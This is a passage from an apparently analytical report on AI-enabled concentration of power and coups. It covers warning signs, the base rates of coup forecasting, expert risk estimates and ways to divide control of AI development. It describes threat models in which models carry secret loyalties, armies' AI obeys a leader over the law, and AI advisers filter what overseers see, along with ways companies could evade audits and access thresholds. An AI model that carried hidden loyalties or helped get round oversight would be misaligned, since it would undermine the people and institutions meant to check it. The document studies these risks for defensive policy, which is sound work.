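The number of officials who leave is also easy to count, but it doesn't show whether AI took over their work. Nord and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 300,000 federal employees left the American government in 2025, many because they were laid off or chose to go. If AI systems do replace officials, the important question is whom the systems obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decides which comes first when they conflict. Instructions that put a president above the law would be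 an obvious warning sign, but instructions that leave the matter open should worry people too. The danger is greatest in bodies that are supposed to check the executive, such as an electoral commission.

Counting the people who can use a company's best model helps show how concentrated access is. A company that withholds the model from the public may still let hundreds of employees and several outside assessors use it, which is very different from letting only the chief executive use it. The number could fall without anyone planning a coup, because many researchers now need access to build the next models and would no longer need it for that if AI did the building. An exemption from monitoring is more suspicious, because an executive can benefit from a model without hiding how they use it.

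The Herfindahl-Hirschman index could be useful for measuring concentration among military suppliers. If three companies each provided a third of an army's AI systems, the index would be about 3,333. But if all three built their systems on one company's model, the index for the underlying models would be 10,000. A defence ministry that published only the first number would make its forces look safer than they were. The share of the army that AI controls is also a limited guide to the risk of a coup, since Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough when nobody else intervened.

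Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors much closer access in the autumn of 2026, but auditing of the American government had weakened the year before, when the president dismissed the inspectors general. The inspectors didn't specialise in AI, but they were among the people who might have noticed an agency misusing it.

An auditor can also lose influence without being dismissed. Forethought thinks that to find a secret loyalty, auditors may need a model's training data, the code that produced the model and a full history of changes to that code. A company could keep its auditor and continue to provide the finished model, but quietly stop sharing everything else. Auditors could reveal this by listing in each published report what they had been able to examine.

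Some signs would need new equipment or software. A *digital fingerprint* is a short code calculated from a model's weights, and even a tiny change to the weights changes the code. If several organisations keep a copy of the fingerprint from the day training ended, any of them can later check whether someone has tampered with the model. This check can't reveal a loyalty that somebody inserted during training, because the weights would already have contained it when the original fingerprint was calculated.

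Forethought also proposes that AI systems raise the alarm when someone asks them for help with a coup. Who receives the alert matters as much as the technology. An alert that goes only to the chief executive is useless if the chief executive made the request, so alerts should go to several people whom no single leader can dismiss.

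## Would the warning signs give reliable warning in time?

A useful warning sign has to meet four conditions. It must appear before power has become entrenched, and people outside the group gaining power must be able to see it. It must be much more common in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. Someone who sees it must also be able and willing to act.

Intelligence agencies watch for warning signs using a method called "indications and warning". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI systems that escape human control. It separates *indicators*, signs that would in theory signal the danger, from *indications*, documented evidence that those signs have appeared. Most of the proposed signs inside AI projects are still only indicators, because nobody regularly looks for them.

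### Three signs and four conditions

The table applies the four conditions to a market sign, a democracy sign and a sign from inside an AI company.

| | Five companies' share of AI compute | V-Dem's score for how well Congress restrains the president | Number of people who can use a company's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it appear early enough? | Probably | Sometimes | Yes, if somebody is counting |
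| Can outsiders see it? | Roughly, from estimates | Yes | Only if the company tells them |
| Does it separate dangerous cases from harmless ones? | Poorly | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Can somebody act on it? | Competition authorities, slowly | Voters, courts and Congress itself | Mostly the company |

Market signs are weakest on the third condition. A company's share of the world's compute can grow because it is shutting out rivals or because it is building data centres that its customers want. Share prices are even harder to interpret. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, pointed out that ten companies, most of them in AI, now make up 38% of the S&P 500 index of American shares. The expert conceded that this "may just be a bubble".

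Falling democracy scores are more informative. When democracies had sustained declines in their V-Dem scores between 1900 and 2022, democracy broke down in 65 cases and survived in ten, with 17 still undecided. But a coup that ends a democracy overnight also lowers its score, so in some of those cases the decline may have been the breakdown itself. The scores are also published only once a year, so if a president began ignoring Congress in January 2025, this would first affect the scores published in spring 2026, about 14 months later. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles almost four times in 14 months.

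The number of people with access to a model could change much earlier, but it is an ambiguous sign. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which can carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls this restriction sensible but also treats the model's hacking ability as a possible route to a coup. Forethought warns that a leader planning a coup could also cite security, so the stated reason can't show whether a restriction is a warning sign. It would help more to know whether the company still records every use of the model, and whether anyone who might object can read those records.

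### What a positive reading means

Even a sign that is much more common in cases that end in a seizure of power than in other cases can produce mostly false alarms when seizures are rare. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 cases, and 2% of them end in a seizure of power. A sign that appears in 80% of those 20 cases and 10% of the other 980 would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms.

| | Seizure of power | No seizure | Total |
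|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Sign does not appear | 4 | 882 | 886 |

The sign appears in 114 cases, but only 16 of them end in a seizure of power:

P(seizure, given the sign) = 16 / 114 ≈ 14%

If seizures of power occur in 2% of cases and a warning sign raises the probability to 14%, there is still an 86% chance that no seizure will follow. If they occurred in only 0.2% of cases, the same sign would raise the probability to less than 2%.

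A 14% chance of real danger justifies an independent audit, but not breaking up a company or removing an official, which would be a mistake about six times out of seven. If an audit costs $10 million, auditing all 114 cases would cost about $71 million for each real danger found, a small sum compared with the damage a coup would do.

A second sign helps a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. It would appear in about 13 of the 16 dangerous cases and 10 of the 98 harmless ones, so a case with both signs has about a 57% probability of being dangerous. A second sign that draws on the same evidence as the first adds much less. For example, three-quarters of the indicators in the pilot index of AI and backsliding measure the general health of democracy, as V-Dem does, so bad scores on the two are hardly independent.

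Nobody knows how reliable the warning signs are for AI, because nobody has yet used it to seize control of a country. Researchers can estimate how often a sign appears in harmless cases, but not how often it would appear before a seizure.

### How combining measures changes the result

A composite index adds another difficulty, because its designers must decide whether a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Suppose a country scores 90 for its courts and 40 for its media:

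arithmetic mean = (90 + 40) / 2 = 65

geometric mean = √(90 × 40) = 60

The geometric mean penalises uneven scores. A country that scored 65 on both would get 65 with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, but the gap between the two means grows as the scores move apart. With scores of 100 and 0, the arithmetic mean is 50 and the geometric mean is 0.

The choice of mean made a large difference to New Zealand's rank in the pilot index. New Zealand ranks 10th of 27 countries under the arithmetic mean, which the designers used because it was simpler. It falls to 19th under the geometric mean because its polarisation score is relatively weak. The rankings hardly changed when the designers altered other parts of the method, such as the weights or the treatment of missing data.

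Neither mean is correct for every purpose. If any one working check can stop a seizure of power, a country is about as safe as its strongest check. But if a plotter needs only one gap, such as an army that obeys a single supplier's AI systems, the weakest score matters most. V-Dem compromises by averaging two versions of its electoral democracy index, one that adds the components and one that multiplies them. Publishing the components as well lets readers see a collapse in one that the average would hide.

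### How well have forecasts worked?

Coups and democratic breakdowns are the events most similar to power concentration through AI that have a long enough record to test warning signs. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward forecast coup attempts with a computer model trained on data going back to 1960. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports that the model scored 0.81 on AUC-ROC in test forecasts for 2010 to 2019. This means that, given one random case with a coup attempt and one without, the model had an 81% chance of assigning the higher risk to the case with the attempt. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

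Beger and Ward's model looks less accurate on a second measure, AUC-PR, which is roughly the share of a model's warnings that prove right, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for giving a warning. The model scored 0.047, about four times better than guessing, since coup attempts occurred in 1.2% of the cases. On average, though, about 19 of every 20 warnings were false alarms, so someone who saw only the first score would trust the forecasts far too much.

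Slower democratic declines seem easier to predict than coups. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* combined three models and more than 400 variables to estimate each country's risk of falling to a less democratic category within two years, such as from an electoral democracy to an electoral autocracy. Its AUC-ROC was 0.85, only a little better than the coup model's, but its AUC-PR was 0.45, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. One likely reason is that countries already in decline often keep declining.

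In *Political Fragility*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data from 1970 to 2019 and tested it on the next three years. The 25 countries it rated most at risk included all but one, Myanmar, of the ten that had coups or attempted coups. The other 16 had none, so here too most of the warnings were false alarms. The model relied more on lasting differences between countries, such as poverty and weak government, than on recent changes, so it was better at showing where a coup might happen than when.

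Individual forecasts show the same limits. Before Thailand's coup of May 2014, forecasters had given the country a 9% chance of an irregular change of leader within six months. That was about nine times the usual six-month chance of about 1%, which is useful. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Beger, Predictive Heuristics, 2014) defends the forecast as 50 times the usual rate, but that rate is for one month.

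Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) reports that the highest risk on the forecasters' list for the first half of 2015 was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. Yemen, where rebels forced out the president that January, was not in the top five. Soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso for about a week that September, after the forecast period had ended. A similar model ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for risk of a coup attempt in 2016 (Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*). A government that watched only the ten riskiest countries would not have been watching Turkey when part of its army attempted a coup that year.

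Warning signs are particularly likely to miss crises in rich democracies. A model described in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 or on Brazil's government buildings in 2023. The students who built it say it relies on conditions such as military influence over government, so it can't detect a crisis that grows out of political rhetoric. An AI-enabled coup could be harder still to predict, because these models are based on coups that needed many soldiers, and the main danger of AI is that a plotter might not need them.

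Forecasting projects also need somebody to maintain them. *CoupCast*, which published monthly coup forecasts, moved to a university in 2021 after its founder changed jobs, and its new team was still preparing a relaunch for 2025.

### Are the experts too pessimistic?

V-Dem's forecasts and scores depend partly on expert judgement, which some political scientists think has become too gloomy. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that need little interpretation, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Of 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer journalists were dying because of their work.

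Little and Meng combined 12 such measures and found no global decline over the past decade. They offer two explanations for why their result differs from V-Dem's. Years of alarming news coverage may have biased V-Dem's experts, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that election results don't show. They think bias explains at least part of the gap. They don't deny that particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by another team, also found no change or a modest decline in the average country.

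V-Dem's researchers replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), which argues that many of the 12 measures set a very low bar. A country can keep the top mark for competitive elections while its government takes over the courts and intimidates the press. Half of the yearly country records are also missing at least two of the 12 measures.

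They also checked whether V-Dem's experts had grown more pessimistic. The experts can revise their old scores, but fewer than 1.4% had done so since 2019, and the revisions were not consistently downward. Between 2012 and 2022, the electoral democracy score clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11, with no clear change in more than 100. General pessimism should have lowered scores more evenly across countries, though this test could miss a bias that affects only countries often in the news.

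In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of single countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. They asked a random half about the world first and their own country second, and asked the others in the opposite order. The group asked about the world first did rate its countries' trends lower, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

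The experts also rated trends in their country's restaurants, and thinking about global democracy first lowered those ratings by 0.08, a statistically significant effect. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts' general mood doesn't affect how they rate their own subject. They may be right, but the margin of error for the democracy question runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the question order is also a much weaker influence than a decade of bad news.

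Little found clearer pessimism in predictions in a later paper, *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*. It examined forecasts of 69 bad events collected by Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, which supports V-Dem's practice of asking people who know a country well.

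The experts' median forecast was still informative. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Taking the median and correcting for pessimism halved the average squared error, although Little seems to have fitted the correction to the same events he tested it on.

The dispute matters more for claims about the whole world than for a warning about one country. The score for the US Congress fell in a year of events that anyone can verify, such as the dismissal of the inspectors general. The experts had to judge how far the score should fall, and a reader who suspects they were too pessimistic could reasonably discount part of the drop.

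### When the people being measured control the data

Verifiable facts can also mislead, because people can change their behaviour once they know what others are counting. Knutsen and colleagues give an example from election fraud. Officials who invent results tend to choose some digits too often, so researchers look for odd patterns in the second digits of local vote counts. Once that test is public, officials can choose the digits at random.

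Measures of concentration in AI could fail in the same way. A company could give 500 employees formal access to its best model but ration the compute so that only three could use it for anything important. It could also gain a rival's staff and technology without a merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a smaller AI company, and licensed its models without buying the company. Britain's competition authority still decided that the deal counted as a merger, then cleared it. Regulators can limit the use of such deals for evasion if the law lets them look at what a deal does, whatever its form.

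Withholding data may be easier than manipulating it. The pilot index leaves out any indicator that is missing for a country, without penalty. If a government scored 80, 60 and 20 on three indicators, its average would be about 53. If it stopped publishing the third, its average would rise to 70. The index handles gaps this way because data were scarce, and it excludes countries or indicators with too many of them, but an index used for real decisions would need to penalize missing data.

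Outsiders already lack most of the important data on AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists measures that could show whether AI has begun to automate AI research, such as how many experiments AI agents run, how long these last and which problems researchers hand over to them. Most of this information is proprietary, so the companies are best placed to collect it, but a warning might lead to restrictions on them. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a company has from its chips, but they can't tell from this whether the compute is serving customers or working for the chief executive.

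*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing it existed. It recommends that governments protect whistleblowers and require companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. Reporting rules work best for things an inspector can check, such as chips. Whistleblowers can reveal what a false report leaves out, but a company whose AI systems do most of the research would have fewer employees who could notice a problem.

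Whoever receives a warning may also keep it private. Cebotari and colleagues did not publish the names of the high-risk countries that had no coup, because of "understandable sensitivities". Naming a country could frighten investors or encourage plotters. But a warning that only the IMF can read will not help the country's courts or opposition prepare.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

People who see a warning often disagree about whether it is serious enough to act on, and the delay helps whoever is gaining power. One remedy is to agree beforehand on what will count as serious and how they will respond.

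The Human Rights Foundation's Tyranny Tracker defines such a threshold for democracies, though it doesn't attach a response. *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding* (El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio, 2026) explains that the tracker uses 45 indicators but no numerical score. The central question is whether courts can still rule against the government on important matters. Once judges predictably approve serious abuses, a country counts as at least partly authoritarian. This test is clearer than a fall of 0.1 on an index. It places Singapore, which the Economist Intelligence Unit calls a flawed democracy, among hybrid authoritarian regimes. Staff still have to judge when a country has crossed the threshold, and the threshold comes late, because by then the courts can no longer help.

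The Tracker borrows part of its framework from the Organization of American States, whose members agreed in 2001 that they could suspend a country that abandoned democracy. When soldiers flew the president of Honduras out of the country in June 2009, the other members suspended Honduras within about a week, but this did not return him to office. Venezuela's government weakened its legislature and courts over many years. In 2018 a resolution that could have led to its suspension won 19 votes, but suspension itself needed 24. The agreement worked better when a violation was obvious than when members could argue about whether one had occurred.

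An AI threshold would therefore have to describe something people can verify. For example, a law might require a company to give independent assessors full access within three days if use of its best model stays limited to fewer than 20 people for more than 30 days, or if anyone uses the model without a record. The company could still restrict a dangerous model for good reasons, but it would have to let the assessors confirm them.

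At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Few of these thresholds concern who controls the model.

A company could evade a fixed threshold by keeping exactly 20 people on its list. The threshold can also become outdated within months, and a threat that nobody foresaw may not cross any threshold. Assessors therefore need the power to investigate below the threshold, and the law should require someone to review the numbers regularly.

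The base-rate calculation suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. One sign, which gives a 14% probability that the threat is real, could trigger an audit. Two independent signs, which raise the probability to 57%, could trigger a temporary freeze on changes to the AI systems that run the army or the police. Either response could start automatically unless an independent body voted to stop it, so that delay would no longer favour the people under suspicion.

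Automatic rules still need people to carry them out, and whoever is under suspicion must not be able to dismiss those people.

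## How likely is extreme concentration, and would dispersed power be safer?

Audits and freezes cost money and delay useful work, so how many a country should accept depends partly on how likely extreme concentration is. The two main estimates are 18% by 2030 and about 10% over 30 years. They can't be compared directly because they describe different events and rest on different evidence.

### What 272 experts expected

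The 18% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk published in June 2026. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. They answered in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Power centralisation had the fourth-highest mean severity, at 3.47, just below the 3.49 of the top three. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organisations took no new steps, and 11% if they took cost-effective ones. When each member of the whole panel chose up to three risks that most concerned them, 23.5%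 named power centralisation, behind only weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 95% interval around the 18% average runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. It measures how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong such experts tend to be. An average can also hide disagreement. If four experts in five said 5% and the fifth said 70%, the average would be 18%, though none of them gave that figure. The panel disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

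### Why this is not the chance of permanent rule by a few

The category's full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so a company that grew very rich from AI and shared little of the money would fit it even if it ruled nobody.

The threshold for catastrophe is also broad. More than a million deaths, a global collapse of democracy or "authoritarian lock-in" would meet it, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. One expert's written comment gave an example with no loss of political rights, in which large companies squeeze out AI start-ups and investors and creditors lose $100 million to $10 billion, which counts as "severe" harm on the scale.

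The scale can also leave out serious cases. It lists an authoritarian takeover under "severe", one level below catastrophic, so a president who used AI to seize a single country might not count towards the 18%. Permanent rule over the whole world by a small group would count, but it is only one of many outcomes that do, so by these experts' own estimates its probability must be below 18%, perhaps far below.

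People who study a risk may also worry about it more than others do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective measures in place, so either the experts were pessimistic or the threshold for catastrophe was low. Political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch overestimated the probability of bad events by about a factor of two. The same correction would reduce the 18% estimate to about 9%, but nobody knows whether it applies here. The panel also finished its work before a year of rapid progress in AI.

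Comparisons between risks may be more reliable than the percentages, because the experts used one scale for all of them. When the experts assumed cost-effective measures, their estimate for power centralisation fell by 7 points, while their estimate for competition between AI developers fell by 10, from about 17% to 7%. One expert's explanation was that the companies building AI are also best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their advantage. However, the organisers did not define "cost-effective", so each expert may have imagined different measures.

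A smaller European survey also found widespread concern. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of respondents in 2024 named concentration of power as a particular concern for democratic societies, ahead of disinformation at 46%. The survey didn't cover how likely respondents thought such concentration was.

### Davidson's 10%

In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson answered a narrower question about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. He guessed "10% or something" for the United States. Without AI, he would have said about 2%.

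Neither number comes from a model or survey. Davidson's reasons were that he expected AI to improve even faster, that the United States showed no interest in regulating AI companies, and that it was doing a poor job of constraining its president. V-Dem's scores for Congress support the last reason. The White House Accord and several bills have appeared since he spoke, but the Accord is voluntary and Congress has passed none of the bills.

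If the 10% were spread evenly over 30 years, the risk over any five of them would be

1 − 0.9^(5/30) ≈ 1.7%

That is about a tenth of the Delphi figure. Davidson thinks the risk will probably arise and be settled within about four years, once AI can replace top researchers and soldiers. After that, AI systems that protect the constitution could make a coup less likely than it is today. He gave no figure for the next five years, but said he sees a risk that soon only because AI might automate AI research.

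### Hadshar's wider case

A coup is only one way for a few people to end up in charge. Rose Hadshar, who works with Davidson at Forethought, describes others in *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address major world problems. She considers a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. She thinks they would get there by seizing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, confusing everyone else about what is happening, or, most likely, by a mixture of all three.

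In her fictional scenario, the US government merges the country's AI development into one secret project to stay ahead of China. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats on the project's governing council and also supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 the AI systems of Apex and one other company draft most proposals, assess the options and filter what other council members see, so the executives no longer need to seize control openly, though they could.

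Hadshar also considers whether a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI could outgrow everyone else. If it started with half of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would reach 99% of the total after about 20 years, because its output relative to everyone else's would rise by a factor of 1.3/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. She notes that it would have to give up some trade and stop its technology from spreading. Preventing that spread for 20 years seems very hard when open-weight models trail the best public ones by only a few months.

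Hadshar gives no probability, though she calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely". Her claims about automation rely partly on a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the same survey, the 50% date for automating every occupation was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on wording.

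The most obvious objection to expecting extreme concentration is that almost everybody, including most powerful people, would lose from it and so has a reason to prevent it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar answers that events may move too fast, that people may not understand them in time, and that the leaders may become rich enough to buy off anyone who could stop them. She adds that AI companies and the United States already compete for dominance, although racing could leave everyone worse off. These are good reasons not to rely on self-interest alone, but they don't show that it will fail, and Hadshar accepts that existing checks might hold.

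Extreme concentration might also be less terrible than it sounds, because AI could make everyone rich and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to jail or torture opponents. Hadshar finds this unconvincing, because people willing to seize power are more likely to have other bad traits and nothing would make them keep their promises. The Khmer Rouge, who faced no effective check, murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. Even kind rulers could make their moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans would have done if they had been able to lock in their values.

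She also thinks work on the problem could backfire. Detailed accounts of how to seize power might inspire someone to try, and a public panic could persuade rivals to grab power first.

### If institutions change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI could transform society. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast its capabilities improve. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

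*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by two of them, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Electricity changed factories slowly. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. They took about another 20 years to reach half, because owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. The Danish study that found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours is also consistent with slow change.

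If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a company with the best model can't quickly turn its lead into control of an economy or a state. Suppose it finishes a model six months before its rivals, but hospitals, banks and ministries need three years to adopt it. The rivals will catch up long before most customers are using it. Slow adoption would also keep a ruler dependent on human officials and soldiers for longer, and voters might get several chances to remove a government that was replacing those people with AI.

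Some organisations can move faster than others, however. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it finishes training, and a president can order an army to hurry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says that slow military procurement makes her more worried, because an army that has avoided AI for years won't have learned how to vet it before a crisis forces it to rush. She adds that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal even if many companies had equally good models. But she accepts that institutions could probably respond in time if change continued at its usual speed.

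Slow adoption also does little to limit gradual concentration. The five largest owners of AI compute increased their share from 63% to 71% in two years, and this did not require hospitals or ministries to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover than a slow one. Slow adoption also gives courts, legislatures and auditors more time to act, though they may not use it.

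### The case for fewer developers

Some concentration might make AI safer. A developer without rivals would have no competitive reason to skip safety tests, and fewer people could get hold of a model that helps make biological weapons. Great powers would not go to war with one another if a single country held all the power. Governments that agreed to limit AI could check on one another more easily if they had to inspect three companies instead of 300.

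The number of developers affects two dangers in opposite directions. As in the example of the army's AI suppliers, suppose plotters have a 10% chance of controlling each developer and need more than half of them to seize power. The chance of a seizure is again 10% with one developer and 2.8% with three, and it falls to about 0.01% with ten. Each developer may also release a model that causes a disaster. If a is the chance of that for each developer, s is the chance of a seizure and all the events are independent, then with n developers

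P(disaster or seizure) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ × (1 − s)

| Number of developers | a = 0.2% | a = 2% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 8.5% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 18.3% | 40.1% |

Ten developers are safest when disasters are rare, three are safest in the middle column, and one is safest when disasters are common. Two people who agree about the danger of a coup could therefore disagree about how many developers there should be, because they disagree about how likely accidents are. Nobody knows the true value of a. Three developers are never the worst choice in the table, which is a modest argument for a small number greater than one.

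Real risks are not independent. Competition may raise each developer's chance of an accident, which is a reason to prefer fewer developers. But a lone developer may become careless because no competitor exposes its mistakes. An entrenched ruler may also be worse than an accident, since a country can recover from many disasters but might not be able to remove the ruler.

A plan to end the race by moving to a single developer could make the last stage of the race the most reckless. 80,000 Hours points out that competitors who expect to lose everything may take greater risks during the transition.

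### The case for dispersal

When several developers have comparable models, each can help check the others. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in one company's model could use a rival's model to test it. If one company were far ahead, only its own models might be good enough to run the test, and they might have the same loyalty.

Dispersed power also helps people correct honest mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Mao Zedong's government had the information it needed, but hardly anyone could safely insist on it. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. The famine, which killed tens of millions of people, went on for about two more years.

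Legitimacy is a separate reason to disperse power, because people who will live under a decision about AI have a claim to take part in it, even if a small group would have chosen well. Davidson thinks that even ten rulers would be much less bad than one, though still very bad, because they would hold more varied moral views, have to compromise and be less likely to all be psychopaths.

Whether dispersed power is safer depends largely on who shares it. Ten governments with AI-run armies would check one another abroad, but each might rule at home without needing its citizens. Davidson describes a future in which the United States remains a democracy while China's leader uses AI to make his rule permanent. World power would be divided, but that would not make people in China any freer.

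The kind of AI that developers build may matter as well as how many developers there are. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. They prefer AI that supports human creativity and cooperation.

### Three ways to divide control

| Design | Dangers it reduces | Dangers it increases |
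|---|---|---|
| A single international project | Racing; misuse by outsiders; war over who leads | Seizure of the whole project; mistakes that no competitor catches |
| Several licensed developers with outside oversight | Seizure by one company; careless newcomers; hidden flaws | Regulatory capture; collusion; pressure from officials |
| Wide open-weight release | Dependence on a few companies; secret limits on what a model can do | Weapons and hacking; removal of safeguards; mistakes that nobody can undo |

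**A single international project** would do the most to end racing if every leading country joined. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. An AI project would face the same difficulty if the leading country asked others to stop before it gave up its own advantage.

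Hadshar warns that the project's central committee could become the small group making all the decisions. Giving several governments a say reduces this danger only if they can judge what the project tells them, which the council members in her story could not. The default also matters. If the project could use a new model unless most members objected, whoever runs it would benefit from every delay.

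**Several licensed developers** would keep some of the checks that competition provides. Having more than one regulator can also help, as it did with the drug thalidomide. West Germany had allowed its sale since 1957, but Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it in 1960. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Refusing to license an AI model would protect a country less, because a model released elsewhere can still be used to attack its computers.

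Licensing also gives officials power over the companies, so a safeguard against a chief executive seizing power could help a president do so. In the same interview, which The Cognitive Revolution republished from the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson distinguishes between letting a government set broad limits on what AI may do and letting it command the AI. The power to forbid AI from helping with a coup doesn't give a regulator the ability to launch one. That power would be safer still if companies could appeal the regulator's decisions in court and the legislature could see every decision.

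**Wide open-weight release** gives people access that no company or government can easily withdraw. Researchers can examine the model, and a small country can adapt it to its own needs. But nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons, and a user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A ruler could also download the model, remove any training to obey the law and run it on far more computers than citizens have. Open weights are therefore a better defence against a dominant AI company than against a dominant state.

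These designs can apply to different models at the same time. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Developers could publish a model's weights once tests showed that society could cope with its misuse, while a few licensed companies kept more dangerous models under supervision. This seems better than using one design for all models, because the risk of disaster varies so much between them.

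Whoever decided whether a model was too dangerous to publish would hold considerable power, and the companies that kept exclusive use of it would profit if it were withheld. The decision should therefore belong to a body that gains nothing from the restriction. The restriction could lapse after a year unless that body renewed it, with outside researchers given enough access to argue against renewal.
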